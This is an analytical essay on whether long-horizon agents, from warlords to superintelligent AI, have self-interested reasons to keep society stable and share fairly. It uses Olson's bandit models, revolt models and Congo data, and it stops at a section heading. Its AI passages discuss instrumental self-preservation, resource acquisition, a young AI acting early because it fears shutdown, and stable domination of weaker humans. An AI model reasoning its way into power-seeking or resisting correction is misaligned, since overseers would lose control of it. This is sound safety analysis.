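# Does long-horizon goal pursuit instrumentally favor social stability and fair distribution?

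## The argument and the terms needed to test it

Economists, game theorists and, more recently, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether a powerful agent with distant goals has selfish reasons to keep society stable and distribute wealth fairly. The agent could be a king, a ruling class or an AI system, as long as it can take things by force. The optimistic answer is that it will mostly choose not to, because plunder would ruin its own prospects and an agent that looks far enough ahead can foresee this. This argument doesn't assume that the agent is kind, so if it is right, people living under a much stronger power could rely on that power's self-interest.

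Call the side that can take by force the stronger party, and those it can take from the weaker party. The argument then runs:

1. An agent with goals in the distant future needs an environment that lasts: people who go on producing, institutions that go on working, and its own place among them.
2. Extraction, meaning taking from others what they would not give in free exchange and without regard to their welfare, makes them revolt, flee or produce less.
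3. Over a long enough future, those losses outweigh whatever extraction brings in at the start.
4. A far-sighted agent therefore avoids extraction, keeps the peace and shares fairly.

The conclusion combines three claims. Restraint means the stronger party takes less than it could. Stability means the social order lasts. Fairness means the weaker party gets a decent share, by some standard that still needs to be specified.

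Any of these can exist without the others. A ruler who settles in a territory and taxes it, whom the economist Mancur Olson called a stationary bandit, has reason to leave farmers enough to plant next year, but he may still take as much as he can steadily collect. The AI and nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall, one of the optimists, grants in *The Age of Virtuous Machines* that slavery was unfair yet lasted as a form of social organization for many centuries. A mild and generous king can lose his throne to a cousin. An agent might make its environment most stable by removing everyone else.

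Fairness is the hardest of the three to derive from these premises. The stronger party has a reason to avoid treating people so badly that they revolt, leave or produce less. But this gives it a reason to offer fair shares only if people resist whenever their share is unfair, not just when it becomes unbearable.

### Instrumental reasons

An instrumental reason is a reason to do something because it helps achieve something else. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended two theses about very intelligent machines. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone does not make an agent benevolent. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims would raise the chance of achieving a wide range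 of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

The optimistic argument is also a convergence claim, since it adds peace and fair dealing to the aims that nearly every far-sighted agent would share. *Message to Any Future AI* discusses benevolence as a possible aim of this kind. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, improving one's thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring resources, but not peace or fair dealing.

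Self-preservation supports the opening step of the argument. An agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, even if the agent is a machine that places no value on its own survival. Resource acquisition counts against the argument. Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that cares only about what happens within one small region of space. It would still have reason to harvest matter and energy elsewhere, to build computers that plan the best use of its region and defenses that guard it.

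Bostrom's examples mostly assume an agent without serious rivals. He writes that when agents compete with others of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the analysis in ways nobody fully understands. This qualification matters for all the optimists' claims. Philosophers also dispute how strongly instrumental reasoning favors seeking power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the thesis that it does.

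### What a long horizon requires

"Long-term thinking" sounds like a trait of character. For the argument it has to be a number. The discount factor, written δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to a payoff one period later, compared with the same payoff now. An agent with δ = 0.5 would trade two coins next year for one today. (Economists also use a discount rate r, where δ = 1/(1 + r), so that a high rate means an impatient agent.) A steady income of 1 per year, starting today and lasting forever, is worth

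1 + δ + δ² + δ³ + … = 1/(1 − δ).

δ depends on the agent's patience, β, which is the weight it would give to next year's payoff if it were certain to be there, and on s, the chance that it will be there to receive it. If an agent that loses power receives nothing afterwards, then δ = s × β. A ruler with a 10% chance each year of losing power has s = 0.9. Even if it is perfectly patient (β = 1), it values a payoff next year at only 0.9 of the same payoff today, and a payoff thirty years away at about 4%. Such a ruler may care deeply about posterity and still have a short horizon for its own revenue.

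Suppose a ruler can take 100 from a province now and nothing afterward, or take 8 a year indefinitely, starting now. Restraint is worth 8/(1 − δ), which exceeds 100 only if δ is above 0.92. The perfectly patient ruler who faces a 10% yearly risk values restraint at 80, so he plunders. If the risk is only 5%, restraint is worth 160.

So far this favors the optimists, since more security brings more restraint. But the ruler can also act on s directly, and a long horizon makes doing so very valuable. For a perfectly patient ruler, lowering the yearly risk of overthrow from 10% to 1% raises the value of a steady income from 10 to 100 times the yearly amount. The ruler can lower the risk by giving people less reason to rebel or by leaving them less able to, and the formula gives no reason to choose the gentler method.

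Both numbers need careful interpretation for an AI system. Hall points out that an AI has no fixed lifespan, which favors patience, but a system that expects its developers to shut it down or rewrite it next month still has a short horizon. If Anyone Builds It's *Instrumental Convergence*, an online companion to a book on superintelligence, describes a young superintelligence in this position, which could be pushed to act early because humans might soon build a competitor. It is also less clear what has to survive than it is for a king. Software can copy itself, and Bostrom suggests that for such agents the continuity of the goal may matter more than that of any particular machine. In that case, s is the chance that something with the same goal remains in control.

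Impatience would not reliably restrain an acquisitive agent either. Bostrom considers one that discounts the future exponentially while its resources can grow only at a slower, polynomial rate. Expansion remains worthwhile for this agent because it discounts the resources spent on a probe launched in 100 million years by the same factor as the resources that the probe would bring in.

### Who has argued for restraint, and how

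The AI researcher Mark Waser stated the argument most plainly. Steve Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that AIs without explicit goals to the contrary would probably behave like human sociopaths in pursuit of resources. In *Discovering the Foundations of a Universal System of Ethics*, Waser (2008) offered humans as a counterexample. He later wrote in *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* (2014) that any intelligence with adequate foresight will realize that ignoring others works only briefly before "the villagers start gathering pitchforks and torches."

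The restraint here comes entirely from the villagers. In the forum post *Waser's 3 Goals of Morality*, the agent likewise resolves to be ethical in order to get assistance and prevent interference, and the community punishes those who are not ethical, if only by withholding help. The post calls cooperation and ethics "stable attractors", meaning states that a system tends to settle into, and says that submitting to slavery is not one "when you don't have to". The argument depends mostly on that proviso. A commenter replied that short-sightedness is a human problem, and that some of the ways an AI might destroy humanity come from taking too long a view.

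Waser addresses the obvious objection, which he credits to Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman, that an AI might be too powerful for humans to threaten. He answers with a different mechanism. Many diverse minds outperform a single immense one, he argues, so sociability will eventually become a stronger drive than sociopathy whether or not anyone can constrain the AI. He doesn't say how long this will take, and he concedes that a poorly designed intelligence could be sociopathic for long enough to be a problem. He also argues that moral sense, not rationality, restrains humans, and he proposes building AIs with moral emotions that they cannot edit out. The proposal is sensible, but it means that he does not trust foresight to make an AI sociable.

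Hall (2000), in *Ethics for Machines*, treats moral codes as rules that survived because societies obeying them prospered, often for long-term reasons that no member understood. He expects the same selection among machines. Many AI societies would waste their time fighting and die off, while those that had stumbled on sound morals would prosper. This argument does not require any single agent to calculate well, but it does require many groups to keep competing over a long time. Hall observes that selection no longer operates in a dominant culture, so his mechanism would not apply to an AI that had already become dominant. He recommends giving machines a conscience from the start rather than waiting for selection to produce one.

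Hall addresses horizons most directly in a later talk, also called *Ethics for Machines*. Early chess programs looked only a few moves ahead, so they would take a pawn with the queen and lose the queen on the next move. Hall says that looking further ahead is better in general, and that it makes an agent surrounded by other intelligent minds more honest, because they are likely to discover and punish cheating. He draws on Robert Axelrod's tournaments, in which simple programs played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game where cheating benefits a player in any single round, although both players do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Over many generations, cooperative programs came to prevail. Hall concludes that an agent does best by being slightly nicer than those around it, and suggests that AIs could prove their good faith by publishing the code of their own goals. He also reports that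 the nicest programs, put back among the early cheats, "get eaten alive", so how nice an agent can safely be depends on the agents around it.

Hall's chapter adds two more reasons. First, an immortal agent faces unlimited losses if its wrongdoing is discovered, and "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". Second, it gains from trade even with the much less able. In his example, you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbor Joe can make one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys, which you buy from him for twelve widgets. Making the same bundle alone would have taken you an extra half hour, and Joe saves four hours. The arithmetic is correct, but it compares trading with Joe only to leaving him alone, not to taking over his workshop. Hall also acknowledges a larger weakness: AIs might differ in ability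 far more than humans do, and an early lead would bring more resources, which could cancel the evolutionary pressure toward reciprocity.

More recent writers have argued more strongly for an attractor. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence*, a forum essay co-written with Anthropic's model Claude, compares a selfish superintelligence to a cancer cell, a part that has lost touch with the whole and optimizes only for itself. The essay argues that defection works only for agents too limited to foresee its consequences. An agent that could model everything would see that defecting destroys the cooperative infrastructure it depends on.

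The essay considers the right objection, which is that a capable agent might foresee the collapse and still prefer it if it expected to control the aftermath. It replies that systems descended from today's language models absorb human values from human text and so will not have alien goals. Whether or not that is true, it is no longer an instrumental argument, because the machine's benevolence now comes from having different final goals. Another essay, *Make Superintelligence Loving*, argues from self-interest. Small mammals and fish survived the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs and repopulated the Earth, so a superintelligence that wants some kind of life to outlast a catastrophe has reason to identify with all life. This would justify preserving biodiversity, though a careful collection of samples might serve the same purpose, and it does not obviously justify preserving many people or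 treating them well.

Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, argues that selfishness "defies rationality" because species that collaborate are superior to any single individual, but still foresees conflict over shared physical resources with AIs that have open-ended goals, "especially in the longer run". According to *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, individuals who maximize their own utility tend to exploit one another's vulnerabilities, and the loss of trust weakens the whole society. This is a commons problem, because an exploiter who bears only a small part of that loss may find exploitation worthwhile over any horizon. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, attribute a related problem to how developers build AI. They argue that a very capable problem solver is unlikely to cooperate with others if it has learned to treat the world as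 a fixed source of feedback.

### Usefulness is not concern

The standard reply to this argument is that something can be useful to an agent's goal without mattering to the agent, and that the usefulness can end. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. One might arrange things so that its best plan is to promote human welfare. But if destroying humanity would later yield more decimals, its behavior "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had not changed.

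Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, examined three ways greater intelligence might lead to better behavior: direct instrumental motives, lasting benevolent dispositions, and coming to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged each insufficient or unlikely without deliberate design. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports Fox saying in a talk that instrumental benevolence comes from others' ability to monitor, punish and reward, and that humans may lack this ability over a superintelligence. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a reference article Fox helped write, says that instrumental benevolence holds only between parties of roughly equal power.

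That last condition may be too strict. A much weaker party can still have something worth trading for, and Thompson (2025) models an acquisitive superintelligence that stops short of full predation. Still, if the stronger party has no concern for others, what the weaker party receives depends on what the stronger party's incentives require. There are three broad possibilities.

- **Instrumental benevolence:** the stronger party leaves others secure and with a fair share because doing so serves its own goal.
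- **Indifference:** it gives their welfare no weight and has no use for their cooperation, so their fate is a side effect of how it uses resources. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* offers a comparison with animals: now that people care about conservation, the species under threat are the ones that are costly to preserve.
- **Stable domination:** the order lasts, and the weaker party gets only what incentives and threats oblige the stronger to leave.

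We need a standard of fairness to tell benevolence from domination, and two tests are useful. The less demanding test is whether the weaker party gets more than its fallback payoff, which is what it can secure for itself whatever the other side does. The more demanding test is whether it gets what the two sides would agree on as equal bargainers, with neither able to use force against the other.

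An invented case shows how much these two tests can differ. A ruler and some farmers together produce 100 a year. If they parted peacefully, each side would produce 30 alone. But the ruler can burn the fields, which would leave the farmers with a fallback payoff of only 10. A share of 12 for the farmers therefore passes the fallback test. The second test rules out force, so each side starts from the 30 it could produce alone and they split the remaining 40 evenly, for 50 each. An egalitarian might object that this test removes differences in force but not in productivity, which would matter a great deal if one side were a superintelligence. Another weakness of the fallback test is that the stronger party can lower the other side's fallback payoff. If the ruler buys better weapons and the farmers can then save only 2, a share of 4 passes.

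## Why a ruler who expects to stay takes less than a raider

In the 1920s, warlords ruled much of China. They conquered territory with armed bands, taxed its people heavily and kept much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, was known for using his army against bandits, and he defeated the sizable force of a roving bandit called White Wolf. In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, Olson (1993) asked why most people in Feng's domain seemed to prefer him to the roving bandits, even though he also stole from them and, unlike the bandits, never left.

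Olson argues that staying changes how much it is profitable to steal. A raider who is leaving has no reason to spare anything, since the next raider would take it. People who expect raids produce little, which leaves little to steal. If one bandit drives out the others and takes a regular share as tax, his victims know they can keep the rest. They start to plant and save again, and he collects more from their larger output than he could by taking everything. For the same reason, he forbids anyone to kill or maim his taxpayers. He also pays for public goods, such as order and irrigation, if they raise taxable income enough.

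A ruler who expects to stay has what Olson calls an encompassing interest, a stake in total output large enough that reducing output hurts him. Such a stake requires a monopoly as well as a long horizon. Suppose ten bandits share a valley and all expect to stay for life. A bandit who leaves a farmer some seed corn gets only about a tenth of what grows from it, because the other nine steal too. The bandits may therefore ruin the valley even if they are all patient.

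Olson compares the settled bandit with anarchy because he expected large societies to get their order from whoever could organize the most violence, rather than from agreement. He thought small groups could keep the peace by agreement, since each family's share of the benefit would be worth its effort. In a society of a million, a person who helps establish order gets about a millionth of the benefit but bears the whole burden of helping. Olson claims that subjects do better under a settled bandit than under roving ones, which is a much lower standard than fairness.

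### When it pays to confiscate

A ruler limits what he takes only as long as he expects to keep collecting taxes. Olson describes an autocrat who cares only about getting through the next year. He gains by seizing any convenient asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. He also gains by defaulting on his debts and by printing money, even though prices will rise later. A ruler with no reason to consider the future at all has the same incentives as a roving bandit and becomes one.

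The same test works for any length of tenure. A ruler gains more by seizing an asset when it is worth more than the taxes he expects to collect from it in his remaining time in power. Suppose an orchard is worth 100 and yields 5 a year in tax. A ruler who doesn't discount future income gains more by seizing it if he expects to last less than 20 years. If he faces the same risk of losing power every year, he breaks even at a risk of 5%.

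This arithmetic assumes that the ruler can turn the orchard into 100 coins but cannot run it himself. If it earned 10 a year and he could manage it as well as the owner does, seizing it would bring him 10 a year rather than 5, and the longer he expected to rule, the more he would gain. The effect on everyone else protects the owner from a patient and competent ruler. As Olson says, subjects who fear expropriation invest less, and in the long run tax collections fall. The protection is therefore weaker for existing assets that nobody needs to replace, such as a mine, than for orchards that someone has to keep planting.

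Olson notes that a ruler who is confident of ruling somewhere in ten years still has a short horizon for a province he might lose in war. An heir lengthens a ruler's horizon, because a king who cares what his son inherits has reason to look beyond his own death. Olson therefore thought that subjects had good reason to be sincere when they said "long live the king." He also suggested that this longer horizon helps explain why hereditary rule was so common, even though a king's son is almost never the most talented person for the job.

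### The revenue peak

Olson and the economist Martin McGuire later wrote the ruler's choice as an optimization problem, which Azfar and McGuire, in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*, restate. Total output Y depends on two things that the ruler controls. Spending on public goods, G, raises output. The tax rate, T, lowers it, because people work and invest less when they keep less of what they make. The ruler wants the largest surplus for himself, so he chooses G and T to

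maximize T·Y(G, T) − G.

Write Y_T for the change in output per unit of a small increase in the tax rate, and Y_G for the change per unit of a small increase in spending. At the ruler's best choice,

Y_T = −Y/T and Y_G = 1/T.

The first condition sets the tax rate. A slightly higher rate gives the ruler a larger share of output but reduces total output. He raises the rate until the loss from a further increase would cancel the gain. Above this revenue-maximizing rate, he collects less.

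The second condition sets his spending on public goods. If his tax rate is one-third, he gets back a third of any increase in output, so he spends until the last coin raises output by three coins and returns one to him. The country would gain from a bridge that added two coins of output for every coin it cost, but he won't build it. Olson still thinks such a ruler's public goods often bring enormous gains, because the first things he provides, starting with basic order, are worth so much.

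Neither condition includes the subjects' welfare, and the ruler's own needs do not limit taxation either. Olson points out that an autocrat's most expensive wants are military power, prestige and more territory. He cites the Bourbon kings of France and the Habsburg kings of Spain as rulers who collected all they could, and says that the Roman Empire eventually raised its taxes to at least the revenue-maximizing rate.

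The problem also leaves out time. Skaperdas (2011), in *Proprietary Public Finance*, observes that McGuire and Olson's model is static and so contains no formal argument that a stationary bandit is better than a roving one. An illustration can add the missing step. Ignore public spending, and let output be

Y = Y0(1 − t)^e,

where Y0 is what people would produce without taxes, t is the tax rate, and e measures how strongly they respond to it. If e is 1, a 10% cut in the share that people keep reduces their output by 10%. If e is 2, it reduces output by about 19%.

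The ruler collects tY. Applying the first condition gives a revenue-maximizing rate of t = 1/(1 + e). With e = 1 he takes half of what people produce. But the tax has also halved production, so out of a potential output of 100 the ruler gets 25, his subjects keep 25, and 50 is never produced. (The subjects' loss of welfare is smaller than the loss of output suggests, because they spend some of the time they no longer work on things they value.) Other values of e divide the output very differently:

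| Response to taxes, e | Revenue-maximizing rate | Output | Ruler gets | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 66.9 | 53.5 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 57.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 |
| 1 | 50% | 50.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 44.4 | 14.8 | 29.6 |

Patience matters because people respond more strongly when they have more time. After a sudden tax increase, farmers will still bring in the crop already in the ground, but over the following years they can plant less, hide more or move away. Suppose e is 0.25 in the first year and 2 from then on. A ruler who cares only about this year charges 80% and collects 53.5. If he keeps the rate there, output falls to 4 and his revenue to 3.2. A steady rate of one-third would bring in 30.1 in the first year and 14.8 in every later year. If he must choose one of these two rates permanently, he prefers the lower one when his discount factor, δ, is above about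 0.67.

The sound part of the optimistic argument is that a longer horizon can cut the tax rate by more than half, even if the ruler's feelings about his subjects don't change. But once he gives full weight to the long-run response, more patience doesn't lower the rate further. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.999 leaves his best rate at one-third, because a lower rate would reduce his revenue in every later year.

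The revenue peak depends on how easily people can withdraw their work, not on what they need or contribute, or on what they could have obtained by bargaining without the threat of force. The even split at e = 1 is therefore a coincidence. People who cannot leave, hide their crops or work less have a low e, so a ruler at the revenue peak leaves them the smallest share.

A ruler can also lower e by making it harder for subjects to leave, with guarded borders, or to hide, with a census. If such measures reduced the long-run e from 2 to 0.5, the ruler's revenue would rise from 14.8 to 38.5 a year, while his subjects' income would fall from 29.6 to 19.2. These measures cost money at the start and pay off over many years, so they appeal most to a ruler who expects to stay.

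Olson objected to the phrase "predatory state" because he thought it hid how much better such a ruler is than anarchy. He compared the ruler to "the rancher who makes sure that his cattle are protected and given water," rather than to a wolf that preys on elk. The comparison is fair, and it also shows the limits of the ruler's care. A rancher with a long horizon keeps his herd healthy and well fenced, but he still sends the cattle to slaughter. He looks after them only while they are worth keeping, and this condition also matters when Thompson applies the reasoning to AI.

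### Why a majority takes less

Olson thought that a self-interested majority would tax less than an autocrat, even if its leaders were no kinder, because its members also earn market income. In his example, the revenue-maximizing tax rate is one-third, and the majority earns a third of all market income. At that rate, collecting the last dollar of tax reduces national income by three dollars. An autocrat loses a third of that in tax revenue, or one dollar, so he breaks even. The majority loses the same dollar of revenue plus a dollar of its own earnings. It therefore loses two dollars to collect one, so it prefers a lower rate.

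This effect grows quickly in the earlier illustration. Let e = 1 and suppose that the group in power earns a share m of market income, pays the tax like everyone else, and keeps all the revenue. Its best tax rate is then (1 − 2m)/(2(1 − m)). A ruler who earns nothing in the market (m = 0) sets a 50% tax. A group that earns a third of market income sets a 25% tax, and one that earns half or more takes nothing from the rest. McGuire and Olson proved a more general version of this result. According to Azfar and McGuire, it shows that a government controlled by a sufficiently broad interest redistributes nothing to itself and treats people outside the ruling group as well as it treats its own members.

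So two rulers with the same horizon can behave very differently, depending on how much of their income rises and falls with everyone else's. This doesn't always favor democracies. Olson says a typical American lobby represents less than 1% of the country's earning capacity, so it has reason to keep pressing for favors until they cost society at least a hundred times what the lobby gains.

A better local government also has trouble making up for an extractive one above it. Azfar and McGuire consider an autocrat who lets a province elect its own government with the power to tax and spend. The autocrat's tax rate is already higher than the province's voters would choose. An additional provincial tax would cost them more than the public goods it paid for were worth, so their government neither taxes nor spends.

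### Order can leave people worse off than banditry

Some settled rulers fail to meet even Olson's low standard. In *A Model of a Predatory State* (Moselle and Polak, 2001), rulers who tax for their own ends can leave people with lower output and welfare than either organized banditry or anarchy. One reason is that people who are safer from bandits have more for the ruler to take, so he raises the tax once he provides protection. The new tax can cost them more than the protection is worth. Rulers also choose public goods that raise revenue, which do not always raise welfare. A town wall with a single gate, for example, would keep raiders out and make it easy to tax everything that passes through.

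Moselle and Polak (1997), an earlier version with the same title, extends the model to a long-lived king whose subjects form expectations about the taxes he will set. Its conclusions are similarly pessimistic, so the result matters more to the optimists than if it applied only to short-lived rulers.

Skaperdas gives an example of how order can impoverish people. In it, each of 100 people could produce 1 unit by working all day. Under anarchy, producers have to spend part of the day guarding what they make. Someone who spends a share x of the day guarding produces 1 − x and keeps a share x of it. Producers do best by splitting the day evenly, which leaves each with ½ × ½ = ¼ of a unit. Bandits take the other quarter. People switch between producing and banditry until both yield the same amount per person, so there are 50 producers and 50 bandits, and total output is 25 units.

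Now a ruler hires guards and eliminates banditry. If producers can withhold as much from him as they could from the bandits, there will be 80 producers and 20 guards. Output rises by 15 to 40, but the ruler gets the whole gain and everyone else still ends up with ¼.

Finally, suppose the ruler is better at extraction than the bandits, so that a producer who guards for a share x of the day keeps only x² of the output. Producers respond by guarding for two-thirds of the day, and each end up with 4/27, or about 0.15. Total output is 30, still higher than under anarchy, but ordinary people are about 40% poorer than among bandits. The ruler's profit rises only from 15 to about 15.2, yet Skaperdas notes that the ruler would not commit to the gentler arrangement even if he could.

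These models show only what can happen. The result in Skaperdas's example depends on the ruler being better than bandits at taking things from producers. That seems likely for an organized force that knows where everyone lives, but the example leaves out other benefits of peace, such as fewer deaths, which could be large.

### Armed groups in eastern Congo

Olson's argument is hard to test because most states formed long before anyone kept statistics on them. The eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo is an exception, because armed groups have been setting up and abandoning tax systems there since the 1990s. *On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, 2018) describes one militia that in 2017 controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults. It carried out censuses and tax audits, collected a monthly poll tax, and charged businesses 10% of their turnover, a rate it had set to compete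 with the government's.

To study many such groups, Sánchez de la Sierra reconstructed yearly histories of 239 villages and their 411 mining sites from 1995 onward. A team of ten surveyors spent a week in each village. They trained local people to compile its history, interviewed six to eight households in private, and then compared the accounts.

He used two price booms to find out what makes bandits settle. In 2000, a surge in demand from companies that process coltan, a mineral used in electronics, pushed its price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose sharply after 2006. Porters carry coltan out of the mines in bags of up to 75 kilograms, so anyone who controls the road can tax it, whereas gold miners can easily hide a day's output.

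The armed groups settled where they could tax. A doubling of the US coltan price raised an index of taxation, armed control and protection at coltan mines by 0.16 standard deviations. A doubling of the gold price raised a similar index by 0.33 standard deviations in the villages where gold miners' families lived and spent their money. There the groups taxed things that were harder to hide than gold, such as food market trade. The coltan boom also brought fighting. The share of coltan municipalities attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold municipalities.

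Whether villagers gained depended on who had settled among them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare with an index based on cattle purchases, weddings and migration into the village. Control by a militia raised the index by 0.24 standard deviations, and control by Congolese army soldiers running illegal protection rackets raised it by 0.32. Armed groups that represented outside interests brought no gain. Because bandits may pick villages that are about to prosper anyway, he also tried to isolate their effect using a 2003 peace agreement under which many groups withdrew. With this method, the estimated benefit of a militia grew to 0.71 standard deviations, and he found no reliable effect for the outside groups.

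This fits poorly with an argument based only on self-interest. The outside groups also held territory, collected taxes and often provided security, so they were stationary bandits in Olson's sense. Sánchez de la Sierra argues that the militias and the army had missions that included the population's welfare. In his model, an armed group gives some weight to that welfare as well as to its own revenue. If he is right, part of the benefit came from the groups' concern for the population rather than from how long they expected to stay.

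His data do not fit this explanation perfectly. The gains under militias came mainly from regional militias, which had fairly weak ties to the villages. On average, only 29% of their members shared the village chief's ethnicity, compared with 93% in village militias, and households considered them legitimate in 20% of cases. Village militias had closer ties but were weaker, so a militia's strength may have mattered as well as its concern for the villagers.

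Price booms change what there is to tax, but Olson's claim about horizons concerns how long a bandit can expect to collect. *On the Ends of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra, Henn and colleagues) tested that claim more directly. By 2009, armed groups were taxing, administering and protecting a number of remote villages. An international military operation then permanently stopped them from collecting regular taxes there, and the same groups began violently plundering the same villages. A later version of the study, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024), describes this as a trade-off for weak states. Stopping rebels from taxing a village may make life there more dangerous if the government cannot also stop them from raiding it.

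This is the best evidence for Olson's mechanism, because the bandits and the villages stayed the same while the operation removed the prospect of future taxes, which was the difference between Feng and White Wolf. Revenge or desperation could also push a displaced group toward plunder, but Olson's theory predicts this change. Whether a settled ruler takes less as his horizon grows from ten years to thirty is a separate question.

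### Do long-serving rulers behave better?

*Property and Contract Rights in Autocracies and Democracies* (Christopher Clague, Philip Keefer, Stephen Knack and Olson, 1996) found that, across countries, property and contract rights were more secure in autocracies whose ruler had been in power longer. One of its measures was the share of a country's money that people hold outside cash, for example in bank deposits, which are safe only if others keep their promises. The result fits Olson's theory, but the causation could run the other way, since a ruler who respects property may make fewer enemies and so last longer.

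Long rule appears to slow economic growth, however. Papaioannou and van Zanden (2012), in *The Dictator Effect*, studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East from 1960 to 2009. After controlling for initial income, investment, trade, population growth and schooling, they estimated that each additional year a ruler spent in office reduced annual growth in income per person by about 0.13 percentage points. On that estimate, a country whose ruler has served for 20 years grows 2.6 points a year more slowly than it otherwise would. Long tenure was also associated with higher inflation and weaker democratic institutions.

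A poor economy can affect how long a ruler lasts, so it helps to look at departures the economy didn't cause. Jones and Olken (2003) studied national leaders who died in office and found that growth tended to rise substantially after an autocrat died. Many rulers who die in office are old and have served for a long time, so this is consistent with Papaioannou and van Zanden's result.

The conflict with Olson is smaller than it looks, because his argument depends on how much longer a ruler expects to stay, not on how long he has already ruled. An eighty-year-old president in his thirtieth year of power has a short horizon. Papaioannou and van Zanden suggested this as one explanation in 2012, arguing that as a dictator's horizon shrinks, he turns from a stationary bandit back into a roving one.

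Their own data give only limited support to that explanation. In their sample, about 89% of rulers survived in office from one year to the next, and the chance of leaving stayed roughly the same throughout a reign. With odds like these, a ruler in his twentieth year can expect about nine more years, the same as a newcomer. (The average could still hide a shrinking horizon for each ruler, if those who last for twenty years were more secure to begin with.)

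The same figure suggests that few of these rulers ever had a long horizon. A perfectly patient ruler with an 89% chance of surviving each year would value taxes of 5 a year from the orchard at about 45, less than half of what he could get by seizing it. By Olson's rule, he should confiscate it whether he is in his first year or his twentieth.

Another explanation is that patience is of little use to a ruler who is badly informed. McGuire and Olson's autocrat knows exactly how output will respond to taxes, but a real dictator depends on officials who are afraid to bring him bad news, and the longer he rules, the more he tends to rely on relatives and flatterers. He may want to stay at the revenue peak and not know that he has gone past it. The published version of the study, Papaioannou and van Zanden (2014), attributes the decline to this lack of information and to changes that power causes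 in a ruler's personality, and no longer centers its explanation on the shrinking horizon.

The two sets of studies also measure different things. A ruler can protect the property of people who are already rich while keeping new competitors out, so property may be secure in a country that is barely growing. He may even block growth if it would threaten his hold on power.

Papaioannou and van Zanden found no clear effect of long tenure in oil-producing countries. Olson's theory can account for this, since a ruler who lives on oil revenue depends little on what his subjects produce and has less reason to restrain himself, however long he expects to rule. The harm from long tenure was concentrated in young states and disappeared in those with a long history of government. Older states may have institutions that limit the ruler and outlast him, which would make policy depend less on how long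 he expects to live.

Olson accepted that a strong dictator with unusually good policies can make a poor country grow very fast, but said that such growth lasts only one or two reigns. He also wrote that there is no historical example of a long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who all respected their subjects' property and contracts. No court could hold these rulers to their promises, so property and contracts were safe only if each new ruler had both a long horizon and good judgment. If four out of five rulers met that standard, the chance of five in a row doing so would be only about one in three.

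## How the threat of revolt or removal forces a ruler to share

The farmers and traders in Olson's theory restrain a ruler by producing less when he takes too much. If they can also overthrow him, he has to consider what they could get without him. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that Western elites gave poor people the vote in the nineteenth century to prevent revolution.

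### A threat that comes and goes

*A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) models a rich elite that sets taxes and a poor majority that cannot vote but can revolt. A revolt always succeeds and the elite loses everything, but the upheaval also destroys part of the country's income. The poor threaten to revolt only during recessions, when they have less to lose. Acemoglu's lecture notes *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2024) use a simpler model. In each period the poor manage to organize with probability q, and if they don't, a revolt has no chance of succeeding. The elite sees whether the poor have organized and decides how much to share, and then the poor decide whether to revolt.

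If the elite never shares anything, people gain from a revolt only when the elite's share of national income is larger than the share the revolt would destroy. An elite that takes 30% never has to share if a revolt would destroy 40%, because a revolt would leave the people with 60% of the old income instead of the 70% they already have.

A greedier elite has to offer something while the threat is live. But once the threat passes it has no reason to go on paying, and the poor know this. Let N be what they get per period without concessions, M the most that the elite can give them in a period, and R what they would get per period after a revolt. Temporary sharing keeps the peace if

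N + (1 − δ(1 − q))(M − N) ≥ R.

The factor 1 − δ(1 − q) is the discounted weight of the periods in which the threat is live, including the present one.

Suppose total income is 100 a period and the poor get 20 of it. A revolt would give them 60 a period permanently. The elite can offer them up to 100, but only in periods when the threat of revolt is live. With a discount factor of δ = 0.9, revolt is worth 600 to the poor. If they accept the maximum offer, they get 100 now and an average of 20 + 80q in each later period, where q is the share of periods in which the threat is live. This is worth 280 + 720q, which reaches 600 only if q is at least 44%. If the threat is live less often, the elite must repress the poor or give up power.

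If the poor can organize in 60% of periods, the elite prevents a revolt by giving them 82.5 in those periods and the usual 20 in the rest. If they can always organize, the elite gives them 60 every period, exactly what a revolt would get them, and keeps the 40 that a revolt would have destroyed. If a revolt would leave them only 30, they would get 30. The poor's needs and contributions affect their share only through the threat of revolt.

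In this example, patience makes revolt harder to prevent. At δ = 0.5, the elite can always buy off a revolt, however rare the threat. At δ = 0.99, the threat must be present about half the time for this to work, because patient people care more about how the elite will treat them after the threat has passed.

These results assume that neither side responds to the other's past behavior. Acemoglu also considers an elite that promises to share in quiet periods, knowing that the poor will revolt at their next opportunity if it breaks the promise. In the illustration, this lowers the threshold from 44% to about 9%. At δ = 0.99 the threshold is about 1%, since an elite with a long future has more to lose. This version of the revolt model is the most favorable to the optimists, but it requires the poor to remember a broken promise and act on it together, perhaps many years later. The elite also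 still chooses the cheapest arrangement that prevents a revolt.

### Giving up power

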